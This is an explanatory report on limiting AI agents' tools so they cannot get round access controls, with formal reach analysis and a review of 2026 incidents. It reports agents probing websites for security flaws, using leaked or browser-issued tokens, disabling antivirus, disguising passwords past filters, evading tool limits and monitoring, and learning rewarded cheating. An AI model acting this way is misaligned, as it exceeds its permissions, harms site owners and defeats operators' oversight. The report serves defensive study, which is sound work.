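# Removing or Restricting an AI Agent's Tools So That It Cannot Get Round Access Controls

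## Agents, tools and access controls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Its tools determine what it can do beyond producing text. For example, a search function lets it find pages, and a command line lets it run programs. When a website, file or service refuses the agent access, some of these tools can give it another way in. The people who run the agent can respond by removing tools, restricting what the remaining tools can do, or instructing the agent not to work around a refusal. People in computer security have faced a similar choice since at least the 1970s. Agents are much newer, and most of the evidence about how they behave after a refusal dates from 2026.

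### How an agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the result in a text file. To do this, the agent has to search the emails, retrieve what it finds and write to the disk.

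The model only produces text, and separate software, called the harness, runs the tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The harness gives the model a list of tool definitions. The model outputs a structured call that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next. The cycle then repeats.

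Every action by an agent passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, which gives engineers a place to check it. If the check refuses the action, the model receives only text, often a bare error code, which it has to interpret.

Suppose a research office asks an agent to compile ten years of regional health statistics. The agent has four tools. Its search tool returns lists of pages, and its page fetcher requests a web address and returns the text. Its command line runs any program in the agent's environment, and its package installer adds new ones. The agent collects the first eight years without trouble, but a public data portal rejects the page fetcher's request for the last two. The agent can stop and report the gap, look for a printed yearbook with the same tables, or use its other tools to try the portal another way.

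### Access controls

The portal's refusal is an access control, a rule enforced by a system about who may use a resource and how. Official usage is looser. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions of *access control*, several of them built on "granting or denying specific requests", and gives "authorization" as a synonym. Surapani and colleagues usefully distinguish three terms. Authentication establishes who is asking, authorization determines whether that party may do a particular thing, and access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces that decision.

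*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic picture of access control, in which each thing that needs protection has a wall around it, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has. A login fits this picture exactly, but other everyday controls fit it less well. A newspaper's paywall may only count a reader's visits, using a small file in the reader's own browser. An anti-bot filter tries to tell people from programs, for instance by making the visitor type out distorted letters. A network block turns away requests from certain addresses or countries, whoever sends them. Some controls are on the agent's side, such as a company's own firewall that stops outgoing connections to a site.

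A rule that no system enforces is not an access control in this sense. For example, many websites forbid many things in their terms of use but serve their pages to anyone who requests them.

### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is obtaining a blocked resource by a route that the resource's owner, or the agent's operator, did not permit. The definition depends only on permission, not on intent, difficulty or harm. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise define "unauthorized" as contrary to the desire of whoever controls the information, whether or not the act also violates constraints that the system enforces.

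Lawyers disagree about what counts as access "without authorization", which the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans but does not define. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) proposes that only getting past an authentication gate, which requires visitors to prove who they are, should count. Kerr calls everything short of that a speed bump, including hidden web addresses, visit-counting paywalls, network blocks and distorted-letter tests. He argues that the web is open by design and that someone who publishes to everybody cannot exclude one reader just by wanting to. He therefore rejects a ruling against 3Taps, a company that copied advertisements from the site Craigslist. Craigslist had sent 3Taps a letter telling it to stop and had blocked its network addresses, but 3Taps changed addresses and carried on. The judge held that a person of ordinary intelligence would have understood the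 block as a revocation of permission. Kerr replies that people's addresses change all the time and that a block of this kind is no real barrier.

US courts have since moved some way towards Kerr's view. *Authorization as Authentication in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* adopted a "gates-up-or-down" reading, under which the user's motive does not matter, and that the Ninth Circuit then reaffirmed an order that let a small firm keep collecting public LinkedIn profiles.

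Kerr's test seems too narrow here because he is asking when someone should face arrest. He notes that companies can still use contract law against visitors who get past a speed bump. An operator whose agent gets past a portal's network block has a problem whether or not anyone committed a crime. Under the permission definition, 3Taps did bypass a control, and so would the agent.

That still leaves hard cases, and the statistics agent could run into several.

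The agent might find the two missing tables in a public web archive that copied them last year. Using that copy is ordinarily not a bypass, because the portal refused a connection but nobody withdrew the figures, and the archive is a separate resource open to everyone. The answer changes if the owner took the tables down on purpose, or if the operator told the agent to leave that data alone. It also changes if the archive holds no copy and fetches the page at the agent's request, because the agent is then reaching the portal through an intermediary. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used a web archive to send requests and retrieve data.

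Or the portal's web page might carry an access key, which it sends to every visitor's browser so that the page can load its charts. Kerr says of the distorted-letter test that the site tells everyone the password. By the same reasoning, his view implies that there is no gate here, because a key sent to everyone doesn't identify anyone. Under the permission definition, the answer depends on how the agent uses the key. The owner set it up to load the charts that any visitor sees, so using it for that is permitted, but using it after a refusal to pull tables that the page never offers is a bypass. A leaked key that the owner issued to one developer is an easier case, because using it means posing as that developer. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes an incident of this type at the US Census Bureau, where the data was public but the route to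 it was not the intended one.

Finally, the agent might write to a colleague who has an account on the portal. If the colleague may share the tables and knows what the agent wants them for, this is how organisations are supposed to work. Saltzer and Schroeder use "propagation" for the further step in which someone with access authorizes someone else. Owners do not always allow this. Kerr would accept a shared password only where the borrower acts on the account holder's behalf and within that role, because otherwise account holders could let in anyone they liked and the owner would lose control of access. A colleague who willingly lends a login against the portal's rules is still helping to bypass its access controls.

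Some of the dispute over the border arises because other tests are also appealing, such as how much effort it takes to get past a control. *What is a Security Mechanism?* (2019), a blog post on the LinkedIn litigation, gives examples that are hard to settle by effort. Is a two-digit password a barrier, or just a sign that reads "Authorized Personnel Only"? If account numbers run in sequence, is trying the next one an attack, and what if only one number in a million is valid? The post leaves these questions open, along with whether the allowable effort shifts as technology improves. Effort looks like a poor test for agents because, as Kerr points out, an address that seems hard for a person to guess may not be hard for a computer.

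Warning is a better candidate, since most people feel that ignoring a clear "no" is worse than walking through an open door. But the "no" may not reach the agent. *What is a Security Mechanism?* describes a firewall that returns a specific code for "administratively prohibited". The technical standard says that the receiving software should make appropriate use of that code, but "should" allows exceptions, and a program may receive only the information that the destination is unreachable. An agent in that position cannot tell a prohibition from a broken cable, and may try a second route in what would be, for a person, good faith. The permission definition still classes the result as a bypass, which is harsh as a judgement of blame but reasonable for deciding which tools an agent should hold.

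### What enforces each measure

Removal means that the agent cannot use a tool at all. The harness enforces this whether or not the model agrees with the rule. It leaves the tool off the list that the model sees, and if the model emits a call to the tool anyway, the harness has nothing to run.

Restriction keeps the tool but limits its arguments, destinations, credentials or times of use. Software outside the model inspects each call or its effects. This check may run in the harness, in the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can touch), or at the edge of the network as an egress control on outgoing connections. The check can block only the accesses it covers, so the system must check every access to every object, without trusting the remembered result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation.

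Prohibition is a written instruction that depends entirely on the model's tendency to follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues write that when developers train a model never to do something, the guarantee is "conditional and statistical" and varies with the input and the surrounding context. An instruction in the prompt is unlikely to be firmer than that. If an agent respected a prohibition 99% of the times it was refused access, and each time was independent of the others, the chance of at least one lapse over a hundred refusals would be about 63%. Independence is unrealistic, since real lapses probably cluster in particular situations, but a small failure rate does add up for software that runs all day.

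Removing or restricting tools can also fail, because someone may overlook a tool or write a rule with a gap in it. But a gap in a deterministic check stays the same until someone finds and fixes it, whereas a model may follow an instruction in every test and ignore it the next week.

### Least privilege

The general principle behind taking tools away is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. These reasons apply even when nobody intends harm, so the principle suits an agent that means no harm and is merely persistent. Saltzer and Schroeder did not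 regard their principles as absolute rules, but they thought a violation was a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to look again at the design.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. In their design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a new agent for each task. The new agent receives only the data the task needs and lasts only until the task is done.

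The difficulty is knowing what a task needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's task depends on what the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the minimum access the agent needs changes, and nobody could have known this before the user typed the request. The statistics agent has the same problem. It needs search and fetching, and the command line is useful for adding up columns. The package installer may seem unnecessary, but the agent could need it to read one year's tables if the office publishes them in an obsolete file format.

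### The argument for taking tools away

The case for removal and restriction, as it applies to agents and access controls, runs as follows.

1. An agent that meets a refusal sometimes tries another route.
2. Operators can identify beforehand the tools that open such routes.
3. Removing or narrowing those tools closes the routes.
4. A written prohibition alone would not do as well.
5. The agent can still do its work.

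Therefore operators should remove or restrict the tools.

The first premise is empirical, and incidents in 2026 support it. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes some of them, in which agents on routine data-retrieval tasks tried to get past security controls. How often this happens is a separate question, and the answer affects how far anyone should go to prevent it.

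Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but an operator could correctly identify a dangerous tool and remove it, and the agent might still be able to do the same thing by combining two tools that look harmless. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why assurances of this kind are difficult. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

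Premise 4 is comparative, so the fact that models sometimes ignore instructions is not enough to show whether it is true. A prohibition takes almost no effort to write, and it can cover routes that nobody thought to list, which removing a named tool cannot do. The premise also allows for using both.

The fifth premise depends partly on what counts as a bypass. The statistics agent could use a command line to get past the portal's block, but it could also use it to unpack the archived copy of the same tables, which it is allowed to use. Removing the command line prevents both, so an operator who counts only the bypasses prevented will underestimate how much legitimate work is lost.

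## What agents do when access is refused

Agents that are refused access sometimes try another route, and there is now plenty of public evidence of this. It is harder to tell whether anyone asked them to, because people often give agents instructions that come close to asking. Hardly anyone has published figures on how often agents try another route.

### An experiment in a simulated company

*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by Irregular in March 2026, describes an early experiment on what agents do when access is refused. Irregular is a security company that works with AI developers to evaluate their models' hacking abilities. It built a network of real servers and applications for an invented firm and gave agents some of the firm's routine jobs. The agents ran on publicly available models from leading developers, which Irregular does not name. The agents' instructions never mentioned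 security.

In one scenario, two agents answered staff questions from a firm's internal wiki. A lead agent planned the research, and an analyst agent did it, using a command line, internet access and an ordinary user's login. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, but the answer was only in a restricted report. The analyst got an "access denied" message, apologised to the lead and said it could not get the report. The lead made increasingly frantic demands and eventually ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's software, used it to read the report and returned the answer.

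The other two scenarios began with a person who meant harm. In one, an intruder asked the agent that ran a backup server to download a malicious file, and the antivirus program blocked the download. Irregular reports that the agent was very likely to give up then, but in one run it found an administrator's password, switched off the antivirus program and saved the file. In the other, a user told two agents that wrote social media posts to include the login details from a technical document, and claimed that management had approved this. The agents refused in most runs, but in some they disguised the password until it got past the filter meant to catch it.

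Irregular gives no run counts, only words such as "most" and "sometimes", so its study can show that this behaviour happens but not how common it is. The study is also a doubtful example of agents acting unasked. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and an order to have its subordinates "creatively work around any obstacles". The backup agent's instructions included an order not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular replies that developers routinely write such instructions to improve performance, which seems fair, and correctly points out that none of them requests an attack. But a new employee with the same orders might well wonder whether a locked page counted as an obstacle. The analyst agent first stopped and reported the refusal, before the lead agent began to pressure it, which suggests that the pressure contributed to what it did later.

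Irregular names four factors that seemed to contribute: freedom to run any code or command, instructions that urge initiative, error messages that tempt the agent, and pairs of agents that encourage each other. All four are plausible, but Irregular did not vary them one at a time and reports no runs with neutral instructions. The study therefore doesn't show how much the freedom to run commands mattered compared with the instructions urging initiative.

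Irregular advises organisations to plan for the agent itself as a possible attacker and to assume that it will use any tool in unexpected ways. It also warns that rewording an instruction to "be creative but not malicious" is unreliable. It tested neither piece of advice. Irregular claims that the invented firm "did everything right" by conventional standards, including least privilege, and that the usual defences failed anyway. That claim goes too far, and the study is poor evidence that least privilege fails. The analyst had an unrestricted command line and the whole internet for what was mostly a reading job, and somebody had followed what Irregular calls a common bad practice by leaving an administrator's password in a file that the backup agent could open.

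### OpenAI's agents on public websites

The incidents on public websites come closer to agents acting unasked, because the tasks were so mundane. Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour, examined traces that agents had left on public web services and found activity going back to 6 March 2026. It attributes some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. The table combines Mint's account of Transluce's first report and the Australian government's disclosures with the second report, by Cable and colleagues.

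| Website | Date in 2026 | What the agents were after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | Seven probes for security flaws, no sign of success |
| Data USA | 28 May | US education data | Twelve attempts at an exploit, no sign of success |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 899 requests, 13 of them attacks, which apparently failed |
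| US Department of Education | 17 June | School statistics | Over 200,000 requests, including a crude attack that failed |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | Public medicines data | Access to public and non-public files |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical data | A public file, taken from a test server |

The Department of Education case shows most clearly what the agents were supposed to be doing. Cable and colleagues matched the requests to a question in a public benchmark of web research, which asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of race-related harassment. The agents seem to have been scored on finding an obscure number, a task that doesn't call for an attack. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those used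 the settings that this question needs, which helps to tie the activity to OpenAI. The Canadian attribution is weaker, and Cable and colleagues say they are not confident in it.

Most of the attempts failed, but that does little to weaken the first premise, which is about whether agents try to get round access controls.

Accounts of the two Australian cases differ. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* calls the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare unsuccessful, whereas Mint reports that the agents ran into anti-bot measures on the main site, moved to the institute's test server, and downloaded a public file from it. Both accounts could be true if CNN was referring only to the main site. The download was a bypass under the permission definition, even though the file was public, unless the institute had opened its test server to outsiders.

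The Medicare case is the most serious in the table. The agent read files that the public was not allowed to see, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Officials told Mint that the portal holds collected statistics on Medicare and medicines, not individual records, and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. OpenAI also found no sign of access to patient records, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. CNN's description of the case as a hack of the national healthcare database is stronger than the officials' account.

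Many more incidents did not amount to hacking. Cable and colleagues report that agents aggressively used sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states, sometimes against written usage policies. They found no case in these data where agents reached anything non-public. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) lists more than ten other websites that agents used for unauthorised communications.

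In its own account, published on 25 September, OpenAI confirmed the use of developer credentials at the Census Bureau and said that its models had taken public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It found no use of the regulator's credentials and no access to accounts or non-public information there. A spokesperson told CNN that most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research tasks, and that models often use government sites as authoritative sources.

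OpenAI classes all of this as "misalignment". According to Outlook India, OpenAI's reporting framework uses the term for models that take unauthorised actions, evade safeguards or behave in unexpected ways while pursuing a task. Unauthorised action and evasion are close to what this report defines as a bypass. Unexpected behaviour is much broader, since an agent can surprise its developer without breaking any rule, so an OpenAI count of misalignment incidents could not be read as a count of bypasses.

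### Anthropic's review

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a similar review on 9 October 2026. It began in July by checking records of cybersecurity tests, then widened the search to web research tests, training and its own staff's use of Claude. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) lists the four kinds of unintended action that Anthropic reported: running commands on someone else's server, submitting forms on real websites, obtaining data despite a token or fee requirement, and evading the limits on web-fetching tools.

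When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the website and used it to run the calculation on the university's own machine. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that normally costs money by using access tokens that a government website gives to visitors' browsers. One of these incidents happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, outside any test.

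The cases involving forms mostly have little to do with refused access. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page. The case of an unreleased model is closer to a refusal. Its practice copy of a government form would not load, or it had closed the copy by accident, and it filled in the real form instead.

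Evasion of tool limits is the behaviour most relevant to the argument for restriction. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its fetching tools accept, partly to block injection attacks, in which an ordinary-looking request contains harmful commands. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, found a way round the limit. The operator's restriction on the tool was therefore another obstacle that the agents could bypass.

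Anthropic judges the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company ranks them well below the incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that it knows of no customer data involved. The ranking seems right given the outcomes, but those were partly luck. In one of the form cases, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and nothing came of it because the department's system flagged the message as spam. The police said that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the act any less serious.

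### Why agents persist

One explanation is that training rewarded workarounds. Developers train agents partly on automatically scored practice tasks, and a badly designed task may reward a trick. OpenAI found this in its own records when it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they should have used were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. One agent assigned to recreate a program obtained the original, copied the answer and received full credit.

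The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own practice tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on that summer's real incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models went nearly as far. Because the experiment compares the same model before and after the training, it is much stronger evidence than an explanation given after an incident.

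However, all 80 tasks in the experiment were open to cheating, a much higher share than in Anthropic's normal training mix. In a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of the tasks in that mix, including some that were only broken or misconfigured. Some flawed tasks stayed in use for longer because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic hypothesizes only that such flaws were "at least partially" responsible for its July incidents. It also has an interest in the finding that its released models behave better, since it had just spent heavily on cleaning up their training.

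A plainer explanation is that the agent is persisting with its task. Developers want an agent to retry, look elsewhere and change its approach, because one that gave up at the first error would be useless. If a page times out while the statistics agent is collecting its tables, the research office wants it to try again. This persistence becomes a problem when the agent treats a refusal like a timeout. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October review as persistence of this kind, and Search Engine Journal adds that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes an earlier example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively collected login tokens during internal trials. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to finish its task by any means, and thought better instructions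 could correct it.

Persistence and flawed training overlap as explanations, since the persistence presumably comes from training. If the main cause is a minority of training tasks that rewarded cheating, the behaviour should fade as developers repair those tasks, and an operator who removes an agent's tools today may be giving up their benefits to address a temporary problem. If the main cause is rewarding success on long, difficult tasks in general, repairing the flawed tasks will help less. There is some reason to suspect the second cause, because Anthropic described Mythos Preview in its risk report as its best-aligned model to date, yet that model ran its calculation on the university's server.

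The remaining explanation, that agents misread what is permitted, fits several cases well. Haiku 4.5's instructions for the Philadelphia task ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic thinks that the model was producing example text and did not intend to deceive anyone. A token that a website gives to every visitor also looks rather like permission. The clearest support comes from a case in July, when Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One unreleased model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was a real organisation, so correcting the misunderstanding was enough in at least that instance.

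Misreading does not explain every case. The agents that sent seven probes to a university library had already seen normal requests fail, and it is hard to think of an innocent misunderstanding that would lead them to probe for flaws to get a photograph. Anthropic also suspects motivated reasoning, which falls between honest misreading and deliberate evasion. When models in the July incidents met signs that the systems were real, they may have interpreted those signs in whatever way let them carry on. A clearer error message might not have corrected such a misreading.

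Asking the agent is not much help either. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that a model's own explanations of its actions are not a reliable guide to its motives. Outsiders who have only the web traffic know even less. Rewarded workarounds are the best-supported cause, because the behaviour appeared when someone deliberately introduced such rewards. Misreading probably explains many of the milder cases. Ordinary persistence is compatible with nearly all of them, so it is hard to refute and not very informative.

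### Do tight limits provoke workarounds?

Asymmetric Security, which investigated the OpenAI incidents separately, reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 further websites between March and September, including those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. According to The Indian Express (2026), the report suggests that limits on web access and other constraints may have prompted the agents to devise increasingly elaborate ways round them. If so, each tool an operator removes could make the agent harder to control, which would be a reason not to remove tools at all.

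The direct evidence is thin because the investigators worked for only 48 hours, using public data and without access to the agents' reasoning. Part of the argument is an inference that agents passed data through a notification service because their own tools could not download it directly. The report also describes attempts to hide activity, such as a switch to private accounts from 14 June, but the investigators say they would need the agents' reasoning to tell whether this was deliberate. Messages on the notification service expire after twelve hours by default, so records can disappear without anyone trying to conceal them.

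Other sources lend the claim some support. In one of Anthropic's token cases, Mythos 5 was trying to use a local government's property map to work out where a photograph had been taken. Its ability to click through web pages was restricted, and it turned to the tokens instead. The agents in OpenAI's training run also began probing when their proper tools were missing or did not work.

In a weak form the claim is close to a truism, because an agent with free access to everything has nothing to work around. The version that would trouble an operator is that tighter limits lead to more unauthorised access overall than looser ones would, and nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks under both to find out. Suppose an agent meets 100 refusals in a month, tries another route after 10 of them and succeeds 5 times. The operator removes a tool, and now the agent meets 200 refusals and makes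 20 attempts, but succeeds only once. On these invented numbers the limits did provoke workarounds, and the operator was still right to impose them, unless the failed attempts did damage of their own. (They can, since even a harmless question may turn into 200,000 requests to somebody's website.)

Evidence also suggests that an agent often just stops when it lacks an ability it needs. The Hacker News (2025) reports on tests by the research group hTAG, which gave released browser agents risky tasks such as taking over accounts. When an agent did not carry out an action, it was usually because it lacked the technical means, and seldom because of built-in safeguards. These agents were from October 2025, and today's are better at finding substitutes, so the result may not hold for them.

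The claim is most believable for tasks that the limits make impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable in principle before they run it, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or the task cannot be done. Taking away the statistics agent's command line would therefore be less risky if the office also made clear that it would accept eight years of tables and a note about the missing two.

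### What the incidents leave open

Incident reports can't show how often agents try another route after being refused access. They include some of the refusals that led to an attempt, but give almost no information about the total number of refusals, because cases where an agent reads "access denied" and reports what it could not do don't make the news.

Neither of two published figures measures how often agents try to get round a refusal. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a handful of incidents among a very large number of transcripts, but most of those transcripts presumably contain no refusal. In the incidents, the internet connection was already open, so the models had no barrier to get past. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's documentation, gives a more relevant figure for Mythos Preview, with monitoring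 finding circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But a completion is a single output of the model, and an agent produces many of them in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and circumventions were independent, a task with 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of containing one. The rate per refusal would be higher still, perhaps much higher, since most completions do not follow a refusal.

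The known incidents are also a skewed sample. Transluce and Asymmetric Security could see only activity that passed through public services, so they must have missed some incidents, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. However, Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so even very unusual lapses will turn up and make the problem look larger. There is no good way to tell which bias is stronger.

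It is also unclear how well these agents represent the ones that people can buy. OpenAI's disclosed cases come from training and evaluation. Anthropic says the models in its July incidents had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release. It adds that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they select for persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles.

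That caveat applies less to the web research cases, where agents were answering the sort of question customers ask. The safeguards on released Claude models screen for prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware or attack code, and might well stop an agent from probing for security flaws. It is less clear that they would stop an agent from using a borrowed token or routing a request through a public web service, since each step looks ordinary.

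There are also a few cases from real use. Besides the Anthropic researcher's session and the trials of Opus 4.6, Irregular mentions a coding agent, described in a Reddit post, that met a password prompt in February 2026 while trying to stop a web server and found another way to get full control of the machine. In hTAG's tests of released browser agents, one guessed aggressively at discount codes on shopping sites, and another attacked a website's database, unprompted, to extract hidden data. These cases show that the behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't establish how often.

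## What a set of tools can reach

The second premise is that operators can identify in advance which tools open routes to a blocked resource. One way to try is to grade each tool separately. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives each tool a risk level based on whether its effects are reversible, whether outsiders can observe them and whether it transfers anything of value. Searching and reading count as low risk, while deleting files and transferring funds count as high. A tool that falls between two levels gets the higher one.

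This is a sensible way to grade damage, but it fits the problem of access controls badly. A page fetcher would probably get the lowest label because it only reads, yet reading is what a data portal prevents when it blocks an agent. Iyer and Babu also concede that a tool may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others, which their labels do not capture. An operator has to consider all of an agent's tools together to find out whether it can reach a blocked resource.

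### A definition of reach

An agent's reach is everything it can get to by using its tools, alone or together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) defines this precisely enough to calculate. The definition uses a list of the items that matter, such as tools, files, passwords, websites and services, and a set of rules. Each rule has inputs and outputs, and an agent with all the inputs can obtain the outputs. The reach of a starting set of items A is the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in the set.

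The word "smallest" is needed because the set of all items also contains A and is closed under the rules. Without it, the definition would also fit sets that include items the agent cannot get.

The calculation starts with C₀ = A and proceeds in rounds. Each round forms Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in Cᵢ. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one item, so the calculation ends within as many rounds as there are items.

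Take the statistics agent and its four tools. Suppose that a public archive holds a copy of the two missing tables in an obsolete file format, and that four rules apply:

- The search tool gives a list of pages.
- The list and the page fetcher together give the archived file.
- The command line and the installer together give a program that can read the format.
- The file and the program together give the tables.

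The first round adds the list and the program, the second adds the file, and the third adds the tables. If the operator removes any one of the four tools, the calculation stops before it reaches the tables.

An agent that starts with a few abilities can gain many more. In Spera's invented example, an agent that books a trip to Paris starts with two abilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has twelve, including booking flights and selling insurance.

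Spera assumes that an agent keeps whatever it obtains. In practice, logins expire and some sites cut visitors off after a certain number of requests, so the calculation may include things the agent would lose before it could use them. This errs on the safe side for an operator checking that a resource is out of reach.

### Removing a tool never enlarges reach

If a second agent has all of the first agent's tools plus a few more, it can take every step the first can, and so can reach everything the first can reach. Removing a tool can therefore shrink an agent's reach or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

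This partly answers the worry that tight limits provoke workarounds. An agent that loses a tool may try a route it would otherwise have ignored, but that route was already open. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator replaces the tool with something the agent did not have before.

If a set of tools is safe, meaning that it cannot reach the blocked resource, every smaller set drawn from it is therefore safe too. But two safe sets can be unsafe when combined. Spera proves this with three items and one rule, under which the first two items together give the third, which is forbidden, but neither gives it alone. An operator who checks and approves tools one by one could therefore approve two that together open the blocked resource.

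Spera presents this as the first formal proof for systems of this kind, though he acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His company has filed for a patent on the method. The argument is short enough for a reader to check by reading it through.

He also examined 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, and he identified many of the combinations using his own rule, so the figure cannot show how often agents combine tools to get past a control. It suggests that combining tools is a normal part of their work, so reviewing tools one at a time seems inadequate.

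### Breaking every route

A route is a combination of tools that gives an agent access to a given resource. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this as a minimal unsafe set, which gives access to something forbidden but would no longer do so if any one tool were removed. An agent that has every tool in one such set can reach the resource. Removing tools therefore prevents access only if it takes at least one tool from every route.

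Suppose there are three routes to a blocked resource. Route A needs tools 1 and 2, route B needs tools 2 and 3, and route C needs only tool 4.

| Tools removed | Routes still open | Blocked resource within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | C | Yes |
| 2 | C | Yes |
| 4 | A, B | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | None | No |
| 1, 3 and 4 | None | No |

Removing tools 1 and 3 closes two of the three routes, but the agent can still reach the resource with tool 4. Removing tools 2 and 4 closes all three. Removing a single tool would not be enough, because no tool is on every route.

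Security researchers worked out this problem for human intruders long before there were AI agents. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, describes software that draws a graph of every sequence of steps by which an intruder could reach a goal in a model of a computer network. Checking whether a proposed set of removals blocks every sequence takes time proportional to the size of the graph. No known method finds the smallest set that does so quickly in every case. A reasonable shortcut is to remove the step that appears in the most remaining sequences, then repeat until none remain. In the table's example, this picks tool 2 and then tool 4. The shortcut can do worse on other examples, but if no step appears in more than ten sequences, the set it finds is at most about three times as large as necessary.

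The difficulty of the calculation hardly matters for most agents, because a dozen tools have only 4,096 subsets and a computer can check them all. The smallest set of tools to remove may also be the wrong choice. If the agent uses tool 2 all day, an operator might prefer to remove the other three.

Removing only some of an agent's tools can still have some value. In Jha and colleagues' example network, the intruder had four kinds of attack and needed three of them to take over the database. Without the fourth, the intruder could still take it over, but would set off the intrusion detector. An operator who can't close the last route may at least be able to make sure it is monitored.

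### When the agent's effort shifts

An agent's reach determines which bypasses are possible, but an operator also wants to know how likely one is. Suppose five routes lead to a blocked resource, and in any task where the agent is refused access, it has a 20% chance of trying each route and getting through. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one bypass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the operator closes three of the routes by removing tools, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

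That calculation assumes that the agent does not shift effort from the closed routes to the two that remain. If it shifts some, and the chance of success on each rises to 0.4, the chance of a bypass is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so removing several tools has lowered it by three percentage points. If the chance on each rises to 0.5, the chance of a bypass is 75%, which is higher than before the removals, even though the agent's reach has not grown.

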